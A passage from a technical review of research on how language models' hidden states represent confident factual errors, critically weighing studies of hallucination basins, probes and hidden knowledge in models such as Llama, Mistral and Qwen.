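The most obvious objection to Cheang and colleagues is that their labels guarantee one of their results. They define associated errors by a strong response to blocking attention from the subject, and then report that attention from the subject is strong in associated errors. They acknowledge this, and reply that they also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and, separately, those of the last token. Both interventions changed the output about as much for associated errors as for facts, and much less for unassociated errors.

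The reply is only partly convincing. A subject's hidden states affect the answer through attention, so corrupting the states and blocking the attention interrupt the same route at different points. An answer that is sensitive to one will usually be sensitive to the other. The intervention on the last token is more independent evidence. The page-view figures are stronger still, because they come from outside the model and differ greatly between the two classes of error. They confirm that the labels reflect how much the model has learned about a person.

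Cheang and colleagues used a threshold that selected errors that depend on the subject more than an average fact does. These are the errors most likely to resemble facts, so any detector that really measures dependence on the subject had to fail on them. The finding is still not trivial, because a separate signal of truth could have survived the selection, and their probes found only a weak one. But the 0.69 was measured on the errors that are hardest to detect, so it is not the detection rate for hallucinations in general.

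The study also tested only short completions about people, using two base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cheang and colleagues say their results may not carry over to long answers or to models that reason step by step.

Finally, an attention head can matter equally in two runs but pass on a correct attribute in one and an incorrect attribute in the other, so similar dependence on each part of the network does not prove that each part does the same thing. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to examine what the MLP steps added to the subject's state in Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J. They attributed an error to missing knowledge if the right answer never ranked among the top 1% of tokens in those additions, and to a failure to extract the right attribute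 if it did.

Failures of extraction made up 77.9% of errors in Llama-2 and 69.8% in Pythia, but only 32.7% in GPT-J. The test is generous, since the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and some of the right answers may have been there only as loosely related words. In these errors, the early and middle layers retrieved a good deal of information about the right answer, as they did in correct recall, but attention at the last step did not raise it above the subject's other attributes. Recall thus seems to work normally until the network has to select among the attributes it has retrieved. Yu and colleagues could identify this failure because they knew the right answer, which a detector in ordinary use does not have.

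## The view that wrong answers occupy regions of their own

Cheang and colleagues found no region that contained only the associated errors of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Other researchers still argue that wrong answers occupy basins. If the answer "Saskatoon" lay at the bottom of such a basin, the basin's stability would explain why Qwen3-8B gives it so confidently. The idea comes from older work on associative memory, and the researchers who apply it to language models disagree about what the basins contain.

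### Stored memories and accidental ones

An associative memory retrieves a whole pattern from a damaged copy. In the classic design, the Hopfield network, $N$ units each have the value $+1$ or $-1$, and each stored pattern $\xi^\mu$ adds to the connections between units. The units then update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input from the others:

$$s_i\leftarrow \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}s_j\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu}\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}$$

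*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that no update can raise a quantity called the energy, so the network settles at a local minimum of that quantity. This resting state is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin.

Suppose a network of five units stores the single pattern $(+,+,-,-,+)$. If one unit starts with the wrong value, the other four push it back, and the network recovers the pattern. If three units start wrong, the two correct ones flip instead, and the network settles on $(-,-,+,+,-)$. This state is the reverse of the stored pattern and is just as stable, even though the network never stored it.

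False minima multiply when a network stores too many patterns. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) puts the limit at about 0.138 patterns per unit, or about 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Above that limit, interference between patterns also destroys the stored states. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) likens hallucination to a minimum that forms where two or more stored facts interfere. Such a minimum looks like a plausible combination of facts but corresponds to none of them. In this picture, a wrong answer has its own basin, close to those of the facts that produced it.

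The analogy with language models is loose. A Hopfield network repeats one rule until nothing changes, while a transformer (the type of network behind these models) applies each of its layers once and stops. One attention step is equivalent to one update of a modern Hopfield network if its parts are interpreted in a particular way, but *Memory as an Energy Landscape* warns that this does not make a full transformer a modern Hopfield network. Most generative models also have no energy function. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) therefore asks whether an associative memory could be defined by the existence of basins instead. Researchers would then have to show by measurement that language models have basins.

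(The word also has a separate use, for regions in the space of a model's weights. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) reports that stubborn hallucinations sit in narrow basins of that kind, where a small change to the weights alters the loss sharply. The curvature there was on average 2.5 times that for facts. This concerns how the model would respond to different weights, so it does not show where hidden states go.)

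### A default state that traps the computation

Cherukuri and Varshney average a model's hidden states at each layer over 1,000 uninformative contexts, such as an empty string, "The" or "Hello". The average $\mu^{(\ell)}$ is the reference state of layer $\ell$. They define a hallucination basin as a ball of radius $r$ around this state, where computations that enter the ball stay in it and states inside it give the same output whatever the input was.

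Their trapping theorem concerns the first property. Suppose that every layer from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ is contractive on its ball, with a factor of at most $\bar\alpha<1$, and suppose that the hidden state is inside the ball at layer $\ell_1$. Then for every later layer in the block,

$$\|h^{(\ell)}-\mu^{(\ell)}\|\le\bar\alpha^{\,\ell-\ell_1}\,r$$

The proof is by induction. At layer $\ell_1$ the claim is the assumption that the state is in the ball. If it holds at layer $\ell-1$, the state there is still in the ball, so contraction applies once more:

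$$\|h^{(\ell)}-\mu^{(\ell)}\|\le\bar\alpha\,\|h^{(\ell-1)}-\mu^{(\ell-1)}\|\le\bar\alpha\cdot\bar\alpha^{\,\ell-1-\ell_1}\,r$$

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers contract. Cherukuri and Varshney concede that the layers cannot contract everywhere, because the model would then lose all information about its input. They argue that contraction happens locally, when the model has nothing in particular to attend to and spreads its attention evenly.

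They try to derive this in their appendix. They bound the contraction factor by $L_{\mathrm{LN}}(1+L_A+L_F)$, where $L_A$ and $L_F$ limit how much the attention and MLP steps magnify a difference between two states, and $L_{\mathrm{LN}}$ does the same for normalisation. They assume $L_{\mathrm{LN}}<1$ and conclude that a suitable radius makes the whole factor less than 1. This does not follow, because with $L_{\mathrm{LN}}=0.9$ and $L_A=L_F=0.5$, the bound is 1.8, which allows differences to grow. They also assume that each layer normalises the sum it passes on, whereas layers in Llama and Qwen models normalise the input to each step but pass on the sum unnormalised.

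Cherukuri and Varshney's account has a more basic difficulty with confident errors, and they acknowledge that it "fails when confident, incorrect memories exist". After "The" or "Hello", a model has thousands of reasonable continuations, so a state close to the reference state should produce a wide spread of probabilities. It should also produce the same output for Saskatchewan as for any other province. These predictions fit an uninformed guess and the tight cluster of unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues found, but not the probability of 0.987 that the model gave Saskatoon.

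### Several basins for common misconceptions

For those cases they propose several basins, one for each misconception. With centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, every wrong answer's hidden state belongs to the basin with the nearest centre, and the boundaries lie halfway between centres. If the states around each centre follow equally wide bell curves, the probability that a state $h$ belongs to basin $k$ is

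$$P(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{-\|h-\mu_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|h-\mu_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

They present this partition as a theorem, but any $K$ distinct points divide any cloud of states in this way, whether or not it contains separate clusters. They assume the bell curves in their proof.

To decide between one basin and several, Cherukuri and Varshney use an algorithm that sorts the states into $K$ clusters, then check how far the variance within clusters falls below the total. This test is too easy to pass, because splitting data can reduce the variance even when there are no clusters. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half reduces the variance within each half to a quarter of the total. Cherukuri and Varshney also plot clusters for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, and describe them as compact, well separated and matched to different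 misconceptions. The plots are weak evidence for this because the algorithm was told to find clusters.

### The variance ratio and its bound

If errors collapse into a small region and facts do not, then facts should be more spread out. Cherukuri and Varshney measure this with the ratio of the two variances, each taken around the mean of its own class:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{var}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{fact}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{hall}}}$$

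On questions with a single right answer, the ratio was well above 1 in most models: 4.55 and 10.00 for Llama-3.2-1B on two benchmarks, 5.56 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.82 for Gemma-2-2B. A ratio of 4.55 means that facts lay about twice as far from their centre as errors did from theirs. For summaries, which can be correct in many ways, the ratios were 1.45 for Llama and 1.01 for Gemma, and for misconceptions they were 1.16 for Llama and 1.39 for Qwen.

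The theorem meant to explain this pattern points the other way. It states that

$$\rho_{\mathrm{var}}\ge C\log(|\mathcal A|+1)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of valid answers. The bound is lowest for questions with one answer and grows without limit for summaries, while the measured ratio falls from as much as 10 to about 1. Strictly, a small enough $C$ saves the inequality as long as the number of answers is finite. With a thousand valid summaries, Llama's ratio of 1.45 requires $C$ to be no more than about 0.15 (with logarithms to base 2). But then the bound for factual questions is also 0.15, and it says nothing about a ratio of 4.55 or 10.

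The main text describes $C$ as a constant that depends on the model, but the appendix defines it as the variance of the signal in each dimension divided by a limit on the variance of hallucinated states. That second variance is also the denominator of $\rho_{\mathrm{var}}$. If the limit on it may change from task to task, $C$ can be made to fit any result.

Another lemma is supposed to show that facts keep out of the basin. Let $D$ be the distance of a factual state from the centre. The lemma says that if the mean of $D$ is at least $\rho_\star$, then for any smaller radius $r$

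$$P(D\le r)\le\frac{r}{\rho_\star}$$

The proof cites Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its mean but does not limit how often it can be small. Suppose 99% of facts sit exactly at the centre and 1% lie at a distance of 1,000. The mean distance is 10, so the lemma implies that at most 10% of facts lie within a radius of 1, but 99% do. A valid bound also requires a maximum distance $M$, and equals $(M-\rho_\star)/(M-r)$. In this example it gives 99.1%, which is correct but too high to be useful.

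### The scores by task and model

These faults in the theory would matter less if wrong answers had their own regions. To test this, Cherukuri and Varshney divide each hidden state's distance from the centre of the factual states by its distance from the centre of the hallucinated ones. The table shows the AUROC of this score, with the best layer in brackets. FEVER consists of claims to check, HaluEval has one set of questions and one of summaries, and MuSiQue has questions that require several facts.

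| Model | FEVER | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | MuSiQue | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.515 (14) | 0.727 (14) | 0.508 (20) | 0.912 (26) | 0.607 (14) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.670 (8) | 0.983 (3) | 0.681 (10) | 1.000 (1) | 0.741 (12) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.702 (12) | 0.986 (3) | 0.669 (21) | 1.000 (3) | 0.771 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 (18) | 0.984 (24) | 0.663 (18) | 1.000 (3) | 0.738 (21) |
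| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.571 (0) | – | – | 0.944 (25) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.704 (24) | – | – | 0.939 (17) |

Llama-3.2-1B separates all right answers from all wrong ones on MuSiQue at layer 1, before the network has had any real chance to recall a fact. A model of this size could not answer these questions perfectly even at its last layer. The separation most likely reflects a superficial difference between the right and wrong answers, such as length, wording or punctuation.

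The appendix supports this reading, because its templates for HaluEval questions and MuSiQue paste a finished answer into the prompt, and the labels come from the datasets. The scores therefore concern text that the model read, although the main text describes the states as recorded during generation. The score uses the state of the last token, so if wrong answers ended in a full stop more often than right ones, that alone could separate them at layer 1.

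The appendix also shows that the centres in this test are averages of labelled right and wrong answers, not the reference states from "The" and "Hello". The AUROC therefore measures whether the two classes have different averages, which almost any systematic difference would produce. Neither the AUROC nor the variance ratio, which also uses class averages, tests whether errors collapse to a default state.

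The pattern in smaller models reverses in larger ones. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, right and wrong answers separate almost perfectly on factual questions from HaluEval and only moderately on misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the misconceptions score about 0.94, while the factual questions fall to 0.571 and 0.704. A theory in which the type of task determines the geometry cannot explain both results. Cherukuri and Varshney write that scores on TruthfulQA stay near 0.5 in all models, but their own table has none below 0.607. The FEVER results do not fit the theory either, because they class fact verification with the single-answer tasks, yet no model exceeds 0.728 on it.

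Model size may not explain the reversal. The tests on the larger models used at most 1,000 examples instead of up to 20,000, and the range for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval is 0.503 to 0.731. The appendix also includes a prompt for GPT-4 to judge generated answers to TruthfulQA, which conflicts with its statement that all labels come from the datasets. If some runs used generated answers and others used supplied ones, their scores measure different things.

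The causal test has a similar weakness. Cherukuri and Varshney push factual states toward the centre of the hallucinated ones and measure the effect with a classifier that they trained to tell the two classes apart. The classifier's probability of hallucination rises, and by more than when they push in random directions, but moving a state toward the average of one class will normally raise the classifier's score for that class. They also inject the direction into the model during generation, on five prompts, but the reported probability again comes from the classifier. They would have to count false answers to show that the direction causes hallucination.

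### Prompts that go both ways

Akarlar instead looks for basins in token-by-token generation, where the same network repeatedly processes its own output. This process resembles a Hopfield network more closely than a single pass through the layers does.

Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts, and 27 of them drew both right and wrong answers. His counts for individual prompts show that 12 of these contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". Another 8 asked about invented things, 4 were factual, 2 were arithmetic and 1 repeated a popular misconception. (His summary table lists 13 with a false premise, which would make the total 28.) When asked to complete "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times out of 20 and a wrong answer 17 times. In the wrong run he gives as an example, it names Yangon, the largest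 city, much as Qwen3-8B names Saskatoon.

On eight of these prompts, patching states from right runs into wrong ones corrected at most 33.3% of trials. In the other direction, patching one state from a wrong run into a right run at layer 20 made the answer wrong in 87.5% of 24 trials. Akarlar concludes that the wrong basin is wide, easy to enter and hard to leave, while the right path is fragile.

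To accept this, we need to know how often runs go wrong without any patch. In the correcting direction, Akarlar compared his result with plain resampling and with patches from other prompts and from other wrong runs. Both kinds of patch corrected 12.5% of runs. In the corrupting direction, his table lists no controls, neither a right run that continues without a patch nor a right run patched with a state from another right run.

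His counts for individual prompts allow a rough estimate of the model's usual error rate. Across the 27 prompts, 55% of ordinary samples were wrong, 32% right and 13% neither. The eight patched prompts probably have a higher error rate, since only 10.4% of fresh samples on them were right. Among the eight of the 27 prompts with the fewest right answers, at least 74% of ordinary samples were wrong. Corruption averaged 68.5% over all layers and correction 16.0%, so in both cases a patch may have done little more than return the run to the model's usual odds.

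This is inconclusive because a patched run presumably keeps the token it generated before the patch. If that token already begins "Naypyidaw", an unpatched run would hardly ever go wrong, and 68.5% would be a large effect. The control needed to check this is missing, so the asymmetry could reflect either the shape of a basin or merely the fact that this small model is usually wrong on these prompts.

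The two headline figures are also the highest from 28 layers, each tested with 24 trials. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, the highest measured rate would be about 87% by chance alone. For correction, with a true rate of 16%, it would be about 31%. Other runs at layer 20 support this explanation. Corruption ranged from 58% to 67% when Akarlar varied the timing of the patch, and was 58.3% in another run of the same single-step patch. He calls the results for the best layers exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials for each condition.

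He also patched as many as four successive steps. Correction rose from 12.5% to 33.3%, which he takes to mean that escape requires sustained effort. But corruption also rose, from 58.3% to 75.0%, and longer patches simply replace more of one run with another. A preliminary experiment provides better evidence for stability. He removed a direction associated with hallucination from the hidden states, but the signal returned within two or three steps and the model kept hallucinating.

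Nearly all of these results concern uncertain errors, because they come from prompts that the model answers correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Nine prompts produced a wrong answer in all 20 runs. Eight of them were about invented things, and one began with the premise that Shakespeare wrote *Don Quixote*. These come closest to confident errors, but Akarlar's method can't be used on them because it requires correct runs to patch from.

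He applied a probe to the model's state before the first generated token for all 61 prompts. At layer 15, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.776 with how often each prompt led to a wrong answer. The states fell into five loose clusters, but these largely match his categories of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented things and −0.20 among those with false premises. At layer 0, the overall correlation was already 0.621. The probe mostly detects the kind of prompt, which is useful for estimating risk but does not show that wrong answers occupy a region of their own.

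### Wrong wells in GPT-2

A model might also make a confident error by committing to the wrong topic. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) distinguishes three failures. In centre-drift, a weak context leaves the model near the middle of its representation space. In wrong-well convergence, the only one of the three that resembles a confident error, the model commits to a coherent but mistaken cluster. In a coverage gap, the prompt combines ideas the model has never encountered together, and no cluster fits.

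Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and ran GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on them 20 times. No measure separated wrong-well from centre-drift prompts in more than 3 of the 20 runs. Coverage-gap prompts differed slightly, with hidden states about 3% shorter than the rest. All the hidden states pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the nearest cluster centre.

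*Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, also by Korun (2026), tries to remove that obstacle. Whitening subtracts the average state, finds the main directions of variation and rescales them to equal variance. Before whitening, 16 of the 768 directions carried 98% of the variance and masked the others. After whitening, with 30 prompts per type, the average similarity to the nearest centre was 0.180 for wrong-well prompts, 0.172 for centre-drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps.

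That is the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small. After correction for multiple comparisons, wrong-well prompts differed significantly from coverage gaps in 8 of 20 runs and from centre-drift in only 3. Wrong-well and coverage-gap prompts came in the same order in all 20 runs, but every run used the same prompts, so this shows only that the order did not depend on sampling. The choice of prompts can matter a lot. In Korun's tests, an entropy measure separated centre-drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts, but in only 1 run with 30.

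A larger problem is that the prompts don't necessarily produce wrong answers. A typical wrong-well prompt is "The bank announced record levels of", which could concern money or a river. In one sample GPT-2 continued with "deposits", a sensible choice. Korun points out that no labels confirm whether the generated text is a hallucination. The result may be evidence of how GPT-2 handles ambiguous words, but it cannot show where false answers lie.

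### Facts with basins, errors without

The opposite proposal is that hallucinations, unlike facts, have no basins. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, taught a model made-up identifiers, each with its own code, by training small additional weight matrices. A question about a learned identifier brought the hidden state into the basin of the right code. For an identifier the model had not learned, the state drifted without settling. The model's output step produced a confident answer in both cases.

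The geometric margin is the distance from a hidden state to the nearest learned basin. It separated correct recall from hallucination much more cleanly than output entropy did. A detector based on the margin rejected no correct answers, whereas one based on entropy had to reject most of them. The separation also held when a pretrained model without the added training answered ordinary factual questions. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their hallucinations were confident.

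Unlike Cherukuri and Varshney's reference state, this explains how a model can look confident when it lacks the relevant fact. It may also account for their variance ratio. If each fact has its own basin, factual states will be widely scattered, and a ratio above 1 is not evidence that the errors share an attractor.

But Liang and colleagues define hallucination as an answer to a question about a fact the model never learned, and the model has probably learned Saskatchewan's capital. If it learned the false link to Saskatoon as firmly as it learns facts, Saskatoon has a basin too, and the answer would be classified as correct recall based on its margin. Because the method detects the absence of a memory, it should miss errors that come from mistaken memories.

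*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) also finds more order among right answers than wrong ones, but in the text of the answers. Ten base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, and each model answered each question 150 times. A separate program turned every answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The study measured distances between these lists, not between the models' hidden states.

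In most cases, right answers to a question lay closer together than wrong ones. But the two groups overlapped heavily, with the distance between a right and a wrong answer only 1.13 times the average distance within a group. Ricco and colleagues then used labelled answers to find the direction that best separated the groups for each question and model, and the ratio rose to 7.26 along that direction. With two-thirds of the answers labelled, they could classify the rest with 87.2% accuracy, and 30 to 50 labels worked nearly as well. The labels came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with human judgement 87.9% of the time in a check of 1,000 answers.

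One would expect wrong answers to be grouped more loosely than right ones when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones. Onofri (2026), presenting the work at a conference, gave the example of a model that names Carlos Alcaraz as the 2022 Wimbledon men's champion. Other samples might name other players, while all the right ones name Novak Djokovic. Ricco and colleagues also kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, which excludes every self-consistent error. A model that named Alcaraz 150 times out of 150 would produce wrong answers as tightly grouped as any right ones.

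### Regions for answers, whatever their truth

Hidden states may reflect the model's preferences rather than the truth. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use "basin" in another sense, to mean the set of all texts that express the same answer, much like a cluster in semantic entropy. The basin's mass, $m(a)$, is the total probability of those texts.

The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, a direction in its hidden states tracks how concentrated the distribution over answers is,

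$$C_2=\sum_a m(a)^2$$

which is also the probability that two random samples agree. Masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.54, and masses of 0.96 and 0.04 give 0.92. After an answer, another direction tracks that answer's mass. Both directions are supposed to be the same for all questions, and neither depends on whether the answer is true.

Yu, Li and colleagues tested this on base versions of Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Gemma-3 (4 and 12 billion). Probes on the state before the answer ranked two questions correctly by concentration 63% to 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. In a more revealing experiment, they trained probes on the state after an answer to recognise correct answers, using either pairs in which the model preferred the right answer or pairs in which it preferred the wrong one. The labels were accurate in both cases. Across four models and three benchmarks, probes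 trained on the first kind of pair chose right answers more often than a baseline that took the answer with the highest average log-probability. Probes trained on the second kind did worse than the baseline every time.

Probes can learn to identify right answers when trained only on wrong ones. Each training pair contained two wrong answers, and the label marked the one the model preferred. The resulting probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer to 78% of school science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. It had learned to detect the model's preference, which is usually correct on such questions.

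Steering behaved in the same way. In Gemma-3-4B, a direction constructed to favour correct answers raised an answer more when the model already preferred it, whether that answer was right or wrong. The hidden states of confident errors should therefore lie with those of confident facts, and steering toward "truth" may strengthen the errors.

The probe's failure on ordinary questions shows that the signal of preference is stronger, but a weaker signal of truth might still exist. The two conflict in pairs where the model prefers the wrong answer, so a probe trained on these pairs that relies on preference will learn it backwards. Most of the experiments also used answers from a fixed list, so the states after an answer reflect answers the model was given rather than ones it generated.

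A last proposal concerns where the content of a false answer comes from when the question contains little information. Mila, a Quebec research institute, summarizes *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh and colleagues, 2025) in *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*. It reports that a model's middle layers activate more internal concepts as researchers degrade the input and it loses meaning. Akarlar describes these concepts as coherent but insensitive to the input. Mila also reports that suppressing selected concepts reduced hallucination.

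This fits poorly with the idea of a single default state. If noise activates more and more concepts, individual states may be rich in content and far apart. They would still have an average, as any set of points does, but few of them would have to be near it.

### What each account predicts

Most of these accounts agree fairly well about uncertain errors but disagree about confident ones. Some of the entries below are inferences, because the account does not discuss confidence directly.

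| Account | Confident errors | Uncertain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cherukuri and Varshney, one basin | Hard to explain | Close to the model's default state |
| Cherukuri and Varshney, several basins | One cluster for each misconception | Near a boundary between clusters |
| Akarlar | Deep in a wrong basin and hard to correct | Start near a boundary, and early tokens decide |
| Korun | Strongly aligned with one wrong cluster | Near the centre, or aligned with no cluster |
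| Liang and colleagues | Far from every learned fact, despite the confident output | Also far from every learned fact |
| Ricco and colleagues | As tightly grouped as right answers | More scattered than right answers |
| Yu, Li and colleagues | Among the confident facts | Among other answers of low probability |
| Suresh and colleagues | Coherent concepts unrelated to the input | More such concepts as the input gets noisier |

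For confident errors, the prediction of Yu, Li and colleagues agrees best with the measurements by Cheang and colleagues, in which associated errors and facts were mixed together. The main opposing result is a score of about 0.94 for misconceptions in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but it is hard to rely on because of doubts about how the test obtained its answers and labels.

A better test would start with wrong answers that a model generated itself with a probability of at least 0.95. It would pair each with an equally probable right answer to a question of the same form, so that neither confidence nor wording could separate the two groups. If the model's internal states for the wrong answers still formed one or more clusters apart from those for the right answers, confident errors would have regions of their own. Calling those regions basins would also require disturbing the states and checking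 whether the model returned to the same wrong answer more reliably than it returns to a right one.

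## The view that the model holds the right answer but gives another

Qwen3-8B answered Saskatoon, although Regina had ranked second at layer 16. Cases like this suggest that a model can hold the right answer at an earlier layer but output a different one. If so, a confident error doesn't have to come from a false memory, and a better method of extracting answers might correct it.

A model can "have" the right answer in three senses. It may give the answer when the question is reworded, it may give it in some samples from the same prompt, or a researcher may be able to read it from the hidden states while the output is wrong. Each of these can occur without the others. A model that names Regina under one wording may name Saskatoon in every sample under another, and a probe may pick out an answer that never appears in any sample. A correct multiple-choice answer doesn't establish that the model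 has the answer either, because, as *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) warns, a definition can point so clearly to a word that a model could pick it from four options without ever having stored it.

### The right answer among thirty samples

Much of the later work builds on *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024). They had the base and assistant versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B each answer every question in TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, 30 times at temperature 1. They classed each question by the pattern of answers, calling a model "consistently incorrect" on a question if it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the assistant version of Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once.

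Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the Mistral assistant on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. They then used the probe to select one of the 30 samples. The table shows how often the selected answer was right for this model.

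| Pattern among the 30 samples | Random choice | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in at least half, with some errors | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| A right and a wrong answer at similar rates | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten answers, the right one among them | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Same wrong answer in at least half, right one at least once | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Same wrong answer in at least half, right one never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

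For the Welsh town, the probe chose Blaenavon. The probe's success on such questions is the main evidence that the model's states favoured an answer that its output did not. Results were weaker for the other models. On questions with a dominant wrong answer and at least one right sample, the probe was right 43% of the time for the Llama assistant, 35% for base Llama and 27% for base Mistral, where a random choice was right 20% of the time. Over all questions, base Mistral did no better with the probe (62%) than with greedy decoding (63%).

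The last row of the table matters most for confident errors. If the right answer never appears in the samples, the probe cannot select it, so the method cannot show whether the model held it. Thirty samples will miss many unlikely answers, since one with a probability of 1% has only a 26% chance of appearing. Orgad and colleagues separately trained probes to recognise each class from the hidden states. These probes detected consistently incorrect answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 on TriviaQA, but scored 0.84 to 0.90 when a model gave many different answers.

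### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied the missing cases by drawing 1,000 samples for each question and adding the right answer by hand if it did not appear. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be a method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs in the right order:

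$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Two phrasings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs, and a method that scores the right answer higher in five of them has $K_q=0.83$. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. The internal method was a linear probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method has a higher average $K_q$ than every external one.

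In tests on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, all three models showed this gap. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the assistant version of Llama-3-8B to 57% for that of Gemma-2-9B. The third model was Mistral-7B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3%, so these questions are the best candidates for cases where the model holds the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one.

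Chance probably doesn't explain the 9%. A random score would rank the right answer above ten wrong ones about 9% of the time, but a thousand samples about someone's spouse will usually contain far more than ten wrong names. A more serious concern is that the right answer was supplied, while the model generated the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped the probe tell them apart.

Even without such a difference, recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. When a model reads an author's name next to a book title, the name can activate what it has learned about the author, including the title, but a model given only the title must recall the name without that help. The link may be strong from name to title and weak from title to name, in which case the model did not have the answer available when it answered. Gekhman and colleagues also found that choosing the sample with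 the best internal score raised accuracy by a relative 12% over greedy decoding. A further 40% gain was out of reach because the right answers never appeared among the samples.

### Known facts that go wrong under another prompt

Simhi and colleagues prompted a model with three solved examples and a question, then took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers exactly matched the right one. They then asked the same question with only one solved example, after either the "Child" preamble or the "Alice-Bob" story about two students. The story contains deliberate spelling mistakes, and the students need only half marks to pass a test.

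CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence", refers to errors on known facts in which the model's certainty exceeded a fitted threshold. These made up roughly 10% to 40% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. With the Child preamble, about 20% of base Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the assistant version's errors had one of at least 0.9. So even in the assistant version, probably fewer than 20% of these errors would pass a threshold of 0.95.

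High-certainty errors fell on the same questions under the two preambles more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. For base Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the similarity was 27%, compared with 3.6% for random subsets of the model's errors. If each preamble produced 100 high-certainty errors, a similarity of 27% would mean that 43 of them were on the same questions. Something about the question therefore makes a high-certainty error more likely, although more than half of these errors still depend on the preamble.

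*HACK*, a later study by Simhi and others, found that the errors persisted under plain instructions such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based" and under prompts that human raters judged neutral. These tests address the objection that the Alice-Bob story invites mistakes, since a model that continues the story well may answer as a mediocre student would. Told to be fully correct and factual, Gemma-2-9B changed its name for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

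The content of the preamble made little difference. On TriviaQA, Gemma failed on 4.0% of known facts when told to be truthful and on 4.2% with the Alice-Bob story. Across three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the rates were 4% to 6% on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Since all these prompts had one solved example instead of three, some of the errors may come from that change alone.

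The test for knowledge is also more lenient than it looks. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.75 and a single wrong one 0.25. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.9, so the model will give it in all five sampled trials 59% of the time. A small change to the prompt could easily switch the model to the wrong answer. But the model would probably be uncertain when it made such an error, so this explains certain errors less well.

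*HACK* sorts errors by both properties:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

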